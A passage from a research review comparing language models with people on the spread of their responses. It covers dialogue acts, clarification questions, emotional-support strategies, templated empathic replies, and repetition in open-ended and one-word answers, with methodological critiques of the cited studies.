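*Grounding Gaps* found that models produced too few acknowledgements, while the later *Navigating Rifts* (2025) found too many. Different definitions explain much of this. *Grounding Gaps* counted only turns that did nothing but acknowledge. *Navigating Rifts* also counted repeating a request before fulfilling it, as in "I can help you write a story" followed by the story. An assistant that opened every answer this way could score zero on the first count and 100 percent on the second. The studies also used different settings, and the labels in *Navigating Rifts*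 are less certain because the messages used to check the labeller contained only four acknowledgements.

The 2025 study also tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on opening messages from WildChat. When a trained predictor predicted that the user would need more turns to sort out or develop the request, the models asked the appropriate kind of question only 2.2 percent of the time. The predictor was only modestly better than chance. The study also did not collect human replies to the same messages, so the 2.2 percent figure does not measure how much the models differed from people.

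### Questions at different moments

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, examined when people and models ask questions. They used conversations from a Minecraft building game in which an architect, who can see a target structure, gives instructions to a builder, who places the blocks. In 100 dialogues, earlier annotators had marked 182 clarification questions, 218 confirmation questions and 40 ambiguous references, such as "the previous one", which could mean either of two blocks. Madge and colleagues gave several models the conversation up to each of these points and compared the replies with what people had done.

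People almost never asked about an ambiguous reference. They guessed, placed the blocks and then checked with "like that?", which none of the models did. The models sometimes asked before acting. Llama 3.3 70B asked about five of the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the game, while people asked about none. People's questions were mostly about the task, for example which way a row of blocks should run.

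Llama 3.3 asked 383 questions at the 440 points, and people asked 400. The model and the people often asked about different things, which these similar totals don't show.

The study doesn't show how often the models would ask questions in an ordinary turn, because it tested them only where people had asked or where a reference was ambiguous. The builder's prompt also required a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, and the output format had a slot for one. Both probably increased the number of questions.

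Reasoning seems to further increase the number of clarification questions models ask. Telling Llama 2 13B to think step by step raised its count from 276 to 303. Adding a worked example raised it to 327, but the example ended in a clarification question, so Llama 2 may have copied that. DeepSeek-R1 8B, which was trained to reason, asked 354. Llama 3.3 asked the most, though it isn't a specialised reasoning model, so differences in size and training explain part of the variation.

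*Navigating Rifts* reports similar results. The reasoning model o3-mini asked for clarification on 8 percent of one group of unclear prompts, versus 2 percent for GPT-4o. But it also asked unnecessary questions on about 9 percent of the clear prompts, versus 1 percent for GPT-4o. Reasoning may therefore lead models to ask more questions without leading them to ask where people would.

### Instructions, inquiries and informs in newer models

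Counts on models from 2026 also don't show a general excess of informs. *DigitalCoach* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) recorded 72 sessions in which an expert taught a novice to use software such as Excel or Blender. For each coach turn in 18 of these sessions, six models were given the conversation and recent images of the learner's screen, and each generated one sentence. Directives made up more than 53 percent of every model's turns, compared with 26 percent for the human coaches. For Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL 8B, the share was over 80 percent.

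That leaves less than 20 percent for all other acts. Informs alone made up 29 percent of the human coaches' turns in the full dataset, so these two models almost certainly informed too little. Gemini and Claude used more informs and came closer to the human mix. A prompt that listed coaching methods and asked the models to choose the most suitable ones changed their mix of acts very little.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In the full dataset, directives make up 37 percent of the human coaches' turns rather than 26 percent, still well below the share for any of the models. The one-sentence limit may also have favoured directives, because a coach who can write only one sentence will often just tell the learner what to do next.

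In therapy, current models are instead biased towards inquiry, which means seeking information from the client. Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *Move by Move*, gave transcripts of human therapy sessions, cut off before each therapist turn, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra. They drew four replies per turn from each model and sorted the replies into ten therapeutic moves. Inquiry was the models' most common move, and they used it far more than the human therapists did.

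This is the reverse of what GPT-3.5 did in support chats. It also differs from *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026), which found that the support given by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 was mostly advice and information. Newer models may ask more questions. But Baldo and colleagues also used a prompt developed with clinicians and compared the models with therapists instead of crowd workers, and either of these could help explain the difference.

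Models make statements often when people come to them for information. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (Kreutz, Perry and Friedrich, 2025), 32 researchers searched for datasets with ChatGPT or Perplexity, and an annotator marked every dialogue act in each reply. Statements appeared in 98 to 99 percent of replies, questions in 29 to 34 percent and offers in 41 to 55 percent, depending on the task. The study had no human assistants for comparison, so the high rate of statements isn't evidence that models overuse them relative to people.

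The study does show that the share of informs depends heavily on how acts are counted. Nearly all replies could count as informs if each had to have a single label, but when every act is counted separately, statements make up only half of the labels in the free-use task. The question count is also misleading, because most of the questions offered a next step ("Would you like help...?") and so functioned as commissives, like the offer to make arrangements for the lab retreat. ChatGPT made an offer in 85 to 100 percent of its replies, compared with 3 to 23 percent for Perplexity.

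A high share of informs may suit explanation tasks. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B explain black holes, sleep or a board game to 277 people. The model mostly informed. It asked more questions when given a fuller prompt about checking the user's understanding, but the average score on a comprehension test stayed at about 75 percent. With the fuller prompt, people whose model informed more scored slightly higher, though the correlation was weak. The study had no human explainers, so we cannot tell whether the model informed more than a person would.

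### From too many acts to too few

DialoGPT's replies varied more than people's, while later assistants often rely on one or two dialogue acts. There seem to be no counts of DialoGPT's dialogue acts, so this comparison is based partly on examples. A plausible explanation for the difference is that DialoGPT learned from Reddit threads, where many people reply in many ways, and nothing in its training favoured one kind of reply. It was also a small model that made poor use of the earlier conversation.

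A model that ignored the context would use the pooled mix of acts in every context. With DailyDialog's shares, that mix has an effective number of 3.5 acts, compared with only 2.0 for the invented human mix for the question about the bank's opening hours. A weak model can therefore match the corpus as a whole and still be too varied in many individual contexts.

Later assistants follow the context much better, and their post-training rewards complete and immediately useful answers. In *Grounding Gaps*, further training on preference data made an open model agree less with people on all three acts. Rewarding one style of helpfulness may push a model towards the same few acts in different conversations. The role in the prompt probably affects which acts the model favours. For example, it may instruct as a coach, inquire as a therapist and inform as an explainer. This would explain the conflicting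 results better than a general preference for informs would.

However, the older and newer models are hard to compare directly, because researchers tested DialoGPT on everyday conversation and later models mostly in expert roles. Nobody seems to have run both kinds of model on the same contexts and counted their dialogue acts.

### What one reply per context can show

Almost all of these studies have one reply per context, and the temperature is usually unclear.

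| Study | Model replies per context | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | Not stated; default settings |
| Shaikh and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | Not stated; logs from live products, plus model tests |
| Madge and colleagues | Not stated; apparently 1 | Not stated |
| Kreutz and colleagues | 1 | Not stated; live products |
| Fichtel and colleagues | 1 | Not given in the main text |
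| Chen and colleagues | 1 | Default settings |
| Baldo and colleagues | 4 | Not given with the main set-up |

Without knowing the sampling temperature, we can't tell whether a narrow mix of dialogue acts comes from the model or from the way the software sampled from it. With only one reply per context, we also can't tell how much a model's choice of act would vary if it answered the same context again. Suppose one model has a 28 percent chance of asking a follow-up question in every context, while another always asks one in 28 percent of contexts and never in the rest. With one reply in each of 100 contexts, both will produce about 28 follow-up questions, although only the first model's choice would vary within a context.

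A second reply to each context would distinguish the two models. The first would make the same choice twice in about 60 percent of contexts, and the second would do so every time. A few replies per context, such as the four that Baldo and colleagues drew, are therefore enough to estimate how much a model varies on average, but too few to measure its mix in any one context. For example, a model that informs 60 percent of the time will inform in all four replies in 13 percent of cases.

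Even a single reply per context can reveal a mismatch if agreement between people is also measured. If a model used an act with the same probability as people in every context, its expected kappa with a person would equal the kappa between two people. For follow-up questions, GPT-3.5 Instruct's kappa was 0.22, compared with 0.36 between people. This suggests that its probability of asking one differed from people's in at least some contexts, even though it asked the right number overall. The evidence is not conclusive, because the human figure comes from only 50 contexts.

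A higher kappa is not always better. Suppose people ask a question 90 percent of the time in half of all contexts and 10 percent of the time in the other half. Two people would then have a kappa of 0.64, and so would a person and a perfectly calibrated model. A model that always made the more common choice would have a kappa of 0.80 with a person, even though its choice never varies within a context. The same caution applies to studies of simulated users, such as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), which replaces one human turn at a time and compares the resulting sequences of acts.

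A direct test of the inform conjecture would need many human replies to each context, but the total need not be unusually large. The 45,960 human replies that Stasaski and Hearst used would be enough for 50 replies to each of 919 contexts. Model replies would be easier to collect. Eikema and colleagues drew 30 unbiased samples per prompt from OLMo 2 for their decoding experiments, although they did not label them by dialogue act.

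## Do models use a narrower range of moves when they give emotional support?

Models tend to give most people in distress the same few kinds of support, while human replies vary more from one to the next. But a single model reply usually contains at least as many kinds of support as a human one. How much more human replies vary depends heavily on which people the researchers chose for comparison.

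Models rarely reply with only one kind of support, such as advice. They usually combine several, such as sympathy and advice, but they tend to reuse the same combination with different people and in successive replies to the same person.

### A shared template

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,265 responses from six models with 1,290 from people, all written in reply to Reddit posts by people seeking support. The researchers split each response into phrases and gave each phrase one of ten labels, which they call tactics. They used the letters below to describe the order of tactics.

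| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Paraphrasing | P | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Validation | V | "You're not overreacting" |
| Empowerment | E | "You are going to get through this" |
| Reappraisal | R | "That was out of your control" |
| Advice | A | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information | I | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
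| Questioning | – | "How are you feeling?" |
| Self-disclosure | – | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Assistance | – | "Can I do anything to help?" |

In Study 1, 27 paid writers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 responses to 101 posts as if replying to a close friend. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 each answered every post once. Three raters labelled 100 responses with good agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect), and one of them labelled the rest.

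Study 2 used 1,000 posts and newer versions of the models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The human responses were the top-voted Reddit comments of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling. Its average F1 score against the human labels from Study 1 was 0.70 (1 would mean no missed or false labels), but it scored only 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal.

The models in Study 1 paraphrased in 97 to 100 percent of their responses, gave advice in 89 to 99 percent and validated feelings in 90 to 96 percent, but asked questions in only 1 to 11 percent. They never disclosed anything about themselves, while 17 percent of the paid writers' responses and 68 percent of the Reddit comments did. The lack of self-disclosure is weak evidence of a problem, because a model that claimed to have been divorced would mislead the user, but that reason doesn't justify asking so few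 questions.

The order of tactics was regular too. Gueorguieva and colleagues wrote each response as a string of letters, merging immediate repeats, and described the usual order with a regular expression, a notation for patterns in text:

`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

Square brackets list the tactics allowed at that point. A plus sign means one or more of them in any order, and a question mark makes the item optional. The pattern has to start at the beginning of the response. The paper illustrates it with GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone whose rage at a video game had become harmful:

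| Part of the template | Content of the reply |
|---|---|
| `X?` | "I'm really sorry to hear that" |
| `[PV]+` | A restatement of the problem, and reassurance that passion for a game is understandable |
| `[XE]?` | An expression of concern |
| `[AIP]+` | A restatement of the harm |
| `[VXER]+` | Praise for noticing the problem, "an important first step" |
| `[AIP]+` | Time limits, breathing exercises and physical activity, with reasons for each |
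| `[VXER]+` | A reminder that it is only a game |
| `[AIP]+` | Advice to talk to someone trusted or to a therapist |

The reply continues with more reassurance and advice after the template ends, so the template covers 80.8 percent of it. The next table shows how often responses matched the first four parts (the opening) and the whole template. The whole-template figures also count shorter responses that followed the template but ended before its last part.

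| Writer | Opening matches | Whole template matches | Share covered, if matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid writers | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit users | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

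The template is less strict than it looks, because its two alternating groups together contain all seven lettered tactics, which can therefore follow the opening in any order. After the opening, only a question, a self-disclosure or an offer of help can break the pattern, so these three tactics account for the whole drop from 61 to 40 percent among the paid writers. The models' figures drop by only 1 to 7 points. The template mainly detects responses that open by acknowledging the person's situation, move on to advice or information, and leave out those three tactics.

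Although each model answered each post only once, a template match rate close to 100 percent leaves little room for variety among a model's possible responses to the same post. Qwen2.5 matched the template 90 percent of the time, so its average chance of matching on a given post was about 90 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the paid writers. The average gap on a single post is therefore at least about 50 points. This is better evidence of over-concentration than the pooled counts of dialogue acts, although a low sampling temperature could have contributed to it.

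### Which people are the baseline?

The order of the tactics by frequency of use was almost the same for the models and the paid writers, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also used about the same number of different tactics per response, 5.5 for the paid writers and 5.1 to 5.5 for the models. They differed in how much their tactics varied between responses. Four tactics appeared in nearly every GPT-4 Turbo response and made up 3.8 of its average of 5.5, so most of the tactics it used hardly changed from one post to the next.

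Tactic rates correlated at only 0.37 between the two groups of people, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 between older and newer versions of the same model family. The paid writers matched the template 34 points more often than the Reddit users did, a gap about four-fifths as large as the 43-point gap between the paid writers and GPT-4 Turbo. This comparison isn't a proper human control, because the two groups answered different sets of posts, and people labelled one set of responses while Claude labelled the other. Still, it shows that the estimated gap between models and people could change a lot depending on which people are used.

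Neither group of human responses is a typical sample of human support. The paid writers in Study 1 had instructions to write their best empathic response, and Reddit voters had picked out the comments in Study 2. Gueorguieva and colleagues also couldn't rule out that some paid writers used AI, which would make the human match rate in Study 1 too high.

The researchers developed the template on the Study 1 data to describe the models' responses. It held up fairly well on the newer models, but there is no equivalent template fitted to people. The 6 percent figure therefore shows that Reddit users don't follow the models' pattern, but they may have a pattern of their own. For example, a template that began with self-disclosure and moved on to advice might cover many of their comments.

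The models also had a limit of 150 words, while the human writers had none. The limit may have made some of the responses more uniform, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. The length of GPT-4o's responses had a standard deviation of only 8 words, compared with 99 for the Reddit comments. But GPT-4 Turbo did not keep to the limit. Its responses averaged 234 words, the same as the paid writers', and varied almost as much in length, yet 83 percent of them matched the template.

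Five hundred people rated the templated responses from the models in Study 1 as more empathetic than the paid writers' responses. On a five-point scale, the models averaged 4.14 to 4.20 and the writers averaged 3.71. Ratings of single responses don't measure how someone would feel after receiving the same kind of reply many times.

### Many suggestions in one reply

Replies can be similar to one another even if each suggests many ways of coping. For *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) collected 3,652 replies written by four models, laypeople and mental health professionals to people facing online harassment. The models' replies suggested an average of 5.6 ways of coping, compared with 1.3 in the human replies.

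Yet the models' replies were much more alike in tone than people's. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 7 on how well it took the person's perspective. The standard deviation was 0.38 for the models, 1.42 for laypeople and 1.56 for professionals. Some of the models' ratings had little room to vary because they were near the top of the scale, such as an average of 6.8 for encouraging action.

In this study, laypeople and professionals answered the same kind of prompt, so the difference between them can serve as a baseline for how far the models differ from people. Avoidance, such as ignoring or blocking the harasser, made up 75 percent of laypeople's suggestions, 56 percent of professionals' and 35 percent of the models'. The models differed from professionals by 21 points, close to the 19 points between professionals and laypeople. The models were not over-concentrated on this measure, since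 laypeople favoured avoidance more heavily than the models favoured active responses such as reporting the harasser or seeking support.

### Preferred strategies

The idea that models favour certain kinds of support predates these studies. Much of the earlier work used ESConv, a set of 1,300 conversations in which one crowd worker describes a problem and another, with brief training, offers support. The supporters' turns are labelled with eight strategies. In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that models often chose the wrong strategy and had a notable preference for a specific strategy.

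*SweetieChat* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models tend to offer hope, reassure and make suggestions. Human supporters in ESConv most often asked questions (20.7 percent), followed by making suggestions (16.1 percent) and reassuring (15.4 percent). Pooled across all conversations, people used the strategies almost evenly, with an effective number of 7.3 out of 8.

*HEART* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 300 conversation histories based on ESConv. Three people from a pool of 12 wrote the next turn for each history, and each model wrote one. A language model then marked which of 15 strategies each reply contained.

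The benchmark measures balance by taking the percentage of replies that contain each of 15 strategies and calculating the standard deviation of those percentages, which would be zero if all the strategies were equally common. The standard deviation was 16.3 points for people, 20.8 for the GPT models and 21.2 for the Llama models. The Claude and Gemini families were also less balanced than people. The gap between the most and least common strategies was 60 points for people, 71 for Llama, 76 for Gemini and 80 for both GPT and Claude.

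People had favourites too, so the difference is one of degree. The set-up may also have exaggerated it. The prompt included an instruction to acknowledge feelings, which by itself would make some strategies very common. The models also ran at temperature 0, which can narrow the mix. The standard deviation also rises if replies contain more strategies. If every percentage doubled, the standard deviation would double too, even though the relative mix stayed the same.

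In the 20 histories where the person was angry or resistant, human responders more often set boundaries or named the tension, while the models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving they used elsewhere. This is the benchmark's most direct sign that the models adapted too little to the context, but the sample is very small. Overall, human judges still preferred the models' replies in 46.8 percent of comparisons and the human replies in 35.8 percent, with the rest tied.

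### Repetition from turn to turn

*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* tracked the ten tactics across whole conversations. Its main measure, stickiness, is the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the supporter's next turn. Stickiness was 0.50 for Llama 2, 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.56 for GPT-4, about double the 0.27 for human supporters. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, did not reflect this difference, at 0.86 for the models and 0.87 for people.

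The doubling probably overstates how much the models repeated tactics out of habit. A supporter who gives advice in a random 80 percent of turns will follow advice with more advice 80 percent of the time, even with no tendency to repeat. The human supporters used about two of the ten tactics per turn, so at least 20 percent would recur in the next turn by chance, compared with the 27 percent observed. Qwen3 1.7B, a small model in the paper's later experiments, used about 4.5 tactics per turn, so at least 45 percent would recur by chance, compared with the 51 percent observed. Most of the gap between this model and people therefore comes from the model using more tactics per turn.

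Chance may not explain all of the larger models' repetition. They were much more likely to use a tactic if they had used it in the previous turn, while for people the previous turn made little difference. However, the model data came from users' own chats with assistants and the human data from a separate set of 50 conversations, so the people seeking support may have needed different things.

There is limited evidence that users mind repetitive tactics. In 69 conversations with user ratings, people were less willing to use the assistant again when its tactics were more repetitive (correlation −0.29). This was the only statistically significant result among eight correlations, so it could easily be a fluke.

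### Training models to vary their support

One remedy is to choose the strategy separately from the wording. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on ESConv to pick a strategy for each turn, and GPT-4o then wrote the reply. In these conversations, questions made up 19.0 percent of the supporter's strategies, close to the human share, but reassurance made up 25.3 percent, compared with 15.4 percent for people. The total variation distance between the model and human strategy distributions is 0.20. The Llama model also always picked the most likely strategy, so it always made the same choice at a given point in a conversation.

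Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, used reinforcement learning to try to reduce models' preference for certain strategies. They first fine-tuned a model on human replies. For each conversation, they sampled several replies from the model, ten in the main setting, and counted how many used the same strategy as the human supporter. If at least one did, they rewarded low entropy over strategies so that the model would settle on one. If none did, they rewarded high entropy so that it would explore others. They separately rewarded the model for matching the human's strategy.

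On ESConv, this cut the preference bias of Qwen2.5 7B from 2.22 to 1.12, where lower is better, and raised its F1 score for choosing the human's strategy from 8 to 26 out of 100. Fine-tuning alone gave Qwen a bias of 1.79. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bias fell from 2.34 to 1.03. Putting two examples in Llama's prompt was enough alone to lower its bias to 0.81, but gave an F1 score of 13 rather than 24.

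The reward can worsen calibration over structure. Suppose that, at some point in a conversation, 60 percent of supporters would ask a question and 40 percent would offer reassurance. A model that reproduced this split would earn about 0.68 on the entropy part of the reward, while one that always asked a question would earn the full 1. Training can therefore make the overall mix of moves more balanced while narrowing the model's choices in individual contexts. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy and overall preference, which would not reveal this narrowing.

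*Discourse Diversity* targets repetition between turns instead. Its method, MINT, trains a model with a reward for reply quality plus the KL divergence of the current turn's tactics from the previous turn's. The table compares MINT with some alternatives on two sizes of Qwen3. A language model scored empathy from 1 to 5.

| Method | Stickiness, 1.7B | Stickiness, 4B | Empathy, 1.7B | Empathy, 4B |
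|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.51 | 0.57 | 3.60 | 3.75 |
| Prompt listing tactics already used | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.89 | 3.78 |
| Training for quality only | 0.65 | 0.67 | 4.42 | 4.62 |
| Training for quality and change between turns (MINT) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 4.54 | 4.67 |
| Training for quality and breadth within a turn | 0.86 | 0.86 | 3.56 | 3.49 |

Training for quality alone made both models more repetitive. MINT made the larger model less repetitive than it was before training, but left the smaller one as repetitive as before. A prompt that listed the tactics already used reduced repetition more than MINT did on both models, although the abstract describes MINT as better than all the alternatives on both measures. MINT's clearer advantage is that it combined fairly low repetition with high empathy scores.

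Rewarding models for using a wider range of tactics within a turn had the opposite of the intended effect. They used almost nine of the ten tactics in every reply, so they repeated nearly all of them in the next.

None of these methods aimed to reproduce the human mix, and MINT did not reproduce it. Its replies averaged about 170 words and five tactics, while the human supporters averaged 21 words and two tactics. The human replies scored only 2.90 for empathy, so further training towards a higher score could move a model even further from how people respond. The experiments also generated each reply from a fixed human transcript, so we can't tell from them whether a model trained this way would keep varying its support once its own earlier replies were part of the conversation.

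## Do models repeat the same ideas and structures when they follow open-ended instructions?

Models often repeat the same ideas when they follow open-ended instructions, and different models tend to repeat the same ones. It is less clear how much this differs from what people do, because most studies don't include human responses to the same instructions. The best comparison with people uses one-word answers, and models' answers are much less varied than people's. There is less evidence about the order of ideas in longer texts, and very little about layout.

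### Fifty answers to each request

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 requests with many acceptable answers, such as writing a motto for a social media page. The requests came from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Shaikh and colleagues also used. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the main results cover 25 of the models.

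The researchers set the temperature to 1.0 but also used top-p sampling with a value of 0.9, which limits the choice at each step to the most likely tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability. The samples are therefore probably somewhat less varied than the models' full response distributions.

Jiang and colleagues computed an embedding of each response and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. For each model and request, they averaged the similarity over all pairs of the model's 50 responses. The average was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases and above 0.9 in 44 percent. For responses to different requests, the average similarity was 0.1 to 0.2.

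Responses from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, helped only a little. At a temperature of 2.0, 61 percent of the similarities between responses from the same model were still above 0.8.

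In another test, the researchers pooled the 25 models' 1,250 responses to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. But 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 models, so the models were still partly distinguishable.

In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked language models for a metaphor about time. They report that the responses formed just two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

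### One river and a long tail

Another team reanalysed this example in 2026. They used 2,150 of the original time metaphors, which Jiang and colleagues gave them, and collected 750 more from 15 mostly newer models. They then used a language model to record everything each response compared time to.

| | Original responses | New responses |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 43 | 15 |
| Responses | 2,150 | 750 |
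| Mention a river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Mention a weaver or weaving | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| Different comparisons in total | 144 | 37 |

These counts show one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, without a second large group. The two clusters appeared in the original plot, which reduced the embeddings to two dimensions. A plot of this kind keeps less than a fifth of the variation among the 2,150 responses. Clustering methods that used more of the information mostly found between 4 and 44 groups, although a few coarse settings gave exactly two. This isn't an exact repeat of the original analysis, because the 43 models are not the same set as the 25 in the original plot.

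Even after the correction, the models don't look varied. A metaphor that appears in 90 percent of responses dominates more than either of two equally common metaphors would. The rare metaphors also come largely from a few models that offered several to choose from. In the new responses, 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in responses with more than one metaphor. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the team tested, so the river example is not typical.

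### Similar compared with what?

Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests. Almost any two relevant answers to one request would look similar in that comparison. For example, two metaphors about time are more alike than a metaphor about time and an advertisement for phone cases, because they share a topic and a format.

The reanalysis used a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 0.72 when an algorithm grouped their embeddings. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

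A high average similarity can therefore hide large differences in how varied a model's ideas are. Suppose two answers have a similarity of 0.85 if they share an idea and 0.70 if they don't. A model that uses one idea in 90 percent of its answers, and a new idea in each of the rest, would average 0.82. A model that spreads its answers evenly over ten ideas would still average about 0.72. Both models look very repetitive compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated requests, although the second is far more varied.

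On this scale, the lowest averages between different models, around 0.71, could come from answers that mostly express different ideas. Averages well above 0.8 within one model are harder to explain without some repetition. The newer models in the reanalysis also averaged 0.805, so high similarity isn't limited to older models.

The reanalysis concluded that some excess similarity survives the stricter baseline. The responses in the min-p test were above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The size of this excess is uncertain for two reasons:

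- Jiang and colleagues describe the 61 percent as a share of pairs in one place, but as a share of averages in another. An average of 0.82 can include many pairs below 0.8, so the two are not interchangeable.
- The stricter baseline also came from model responses. If models share a writing style, this could raise the similarity between different ideas and make the remaining excess look too small.

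Embedding similarity also combines several kinds of similarity in one number. Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that models resemble one another in meaning but differ in form, and that this number hides the difference.

Even a better baseline can't show whether models match the spread of human responses, because Jiang and colleagues asked people to rate responses but not to write any. Many people might also choose a river as a metaphor for time, since it is a very old and common one. If 85 percent of people mentioned a river, their share would differ from that of the 43 models by only 5 points, but if 30 percent did, the difference would be 60 points. The similarity scores are compatible with either case.

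The reanalysts tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers. They found that rewording the prompt increased the measured variety. Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They acknowledge in their paper that the river-and-weaver description may be too simple and that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation.

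### One-word answers from models and people

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided the problems with embeddings by counting identical answers. The October 2026 version covers 105 models and 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Most of the models answered every prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers about trees, and for 28 of the 96 prompts a single answer made up at least 80 percent. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

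Models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on the same alternative. For example, "mustard" made up 91 percent of the condiment answers other than "ketchup". The one-word limit doesn't seem to cause the agreement, because "oak" was just as common without it. Word frequency doesn't explain it either. If the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how common the words are, the answer they gave most often would have averaged 12 percent of responses instead of 63 percent.

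For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed members of each category around 2004, counting only the first item on each student's list.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer (20 categories) | 36% | 69% |
| Effective number of answers (14 categories, one vote per model) | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| "Oak" as a tree | 31% | 95% |
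| "Orange" as a fruit | 14% | 0.4% |
| "United States" as a country | 66% | 0.2% |

The models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The main exception was countries, because most of the students named their own.

The figures for trees give a rough idea of calibration on a single prompt. The models said "oak" 64 percentage points more often than the students did, so the average total variation distance between a model and the students is at least 0.64. This is well above the 0.40 in the invented lab-retreat example. But the students listed as many trees as they could, while the models named just one. The students were also a narrow group, and a broader population might have a different mix.

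The concentration may also come partly from how companies run their models. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 services ignored the setting, so they may not have sampled at the requested temperature of 1.0 either. Reasoning made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models where Parikh could turn it off. These results therefore describe the responses users get, which may differ from the models' underlying response distributions.

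Emily Wenger, a computer scientist at Duke University, gave 22 models and 102 people creativity tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. According to a newspaper article by 刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, the models' ideas were more original than people's when judged individually, but also more alike.

The census and the creativity tests both measure content. A model that always outputs "oak" could still vary its dialogue acts as much as people do, so neither result provides much evidence about whether models match the human spread of structures.

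### What small samples miss

Fifty responses are enough to find a model's most common answer, but they often miss rare ones. An answer with a 1 percent chance of appearing in each response will be absent from about 60 percent of samples of this size. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) searched 1.13 million poems from 16 models for rare words and rhymes. The prompts covered every combination of 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Nineteen models wrote the prompts, which reduced the influence of any one wording.

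A few words recurred in many of the poems. Every model used "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. Other words and phrases were common in only one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53 percent of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2 percent. The Ministral models began 16.8 percent of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

Yet each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words and used at least 9,817 different rhyming pairs. Matthews and Hamilton call the models "lazy" because they can produce a wide range of rhymes but mostly use a few. A model that can produce every human response may still be poorly calibrated, because it may produce most of them far too rarely.

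The rough human baseline was a set of 1,442 published poems. The most common 1 percent of rhyming pairs made up 31 to 50 percent of all rhyming pairs in the models' poems, compared with 12 percent in the human poems. For content words, the figures were 46 to 62 percent in the models' poems and 25 percent in the human poems.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger collection contains more rare pairs. The top 1 percent of 10,000 pairs is 100, while the top 1 percent of 2,000 pairs is 20, so the larger collection can look more repetitive even if both poets have the same habits. Comparing equal numbers of poems would remove this problem. The human poems also had a different mix of forms and topics, and published poets may be more inventive than most people.

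Each model wrote only about 19 poems for each combination of form and topic, all from differently worded prompts, so the long tail of rare rhymes may come mostly from changes in the prompt. The study shows that the models can use many rhymes across thousands of prompts, but not that they would vary them if they answered the same prompt repeatedly. Likewise, a model could match the human spread across a whole corpus without varying its answers to any one prompt.

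### The order of ideas

Two texts can follow the same plan even if they share few words. *QUDSIM* (Namuduri, Wu et al., 2025) introduces a measure of this similarity based on a linguistic theory that treats a text as a series of answers to unstated questions, called questions under discussion.

The measure, QUDsim, compares two texts in four steps, all of which use GPT-4o:

1. Divide each text into segments that each cover one topic.
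2. Remove names, places and other details from each segment.
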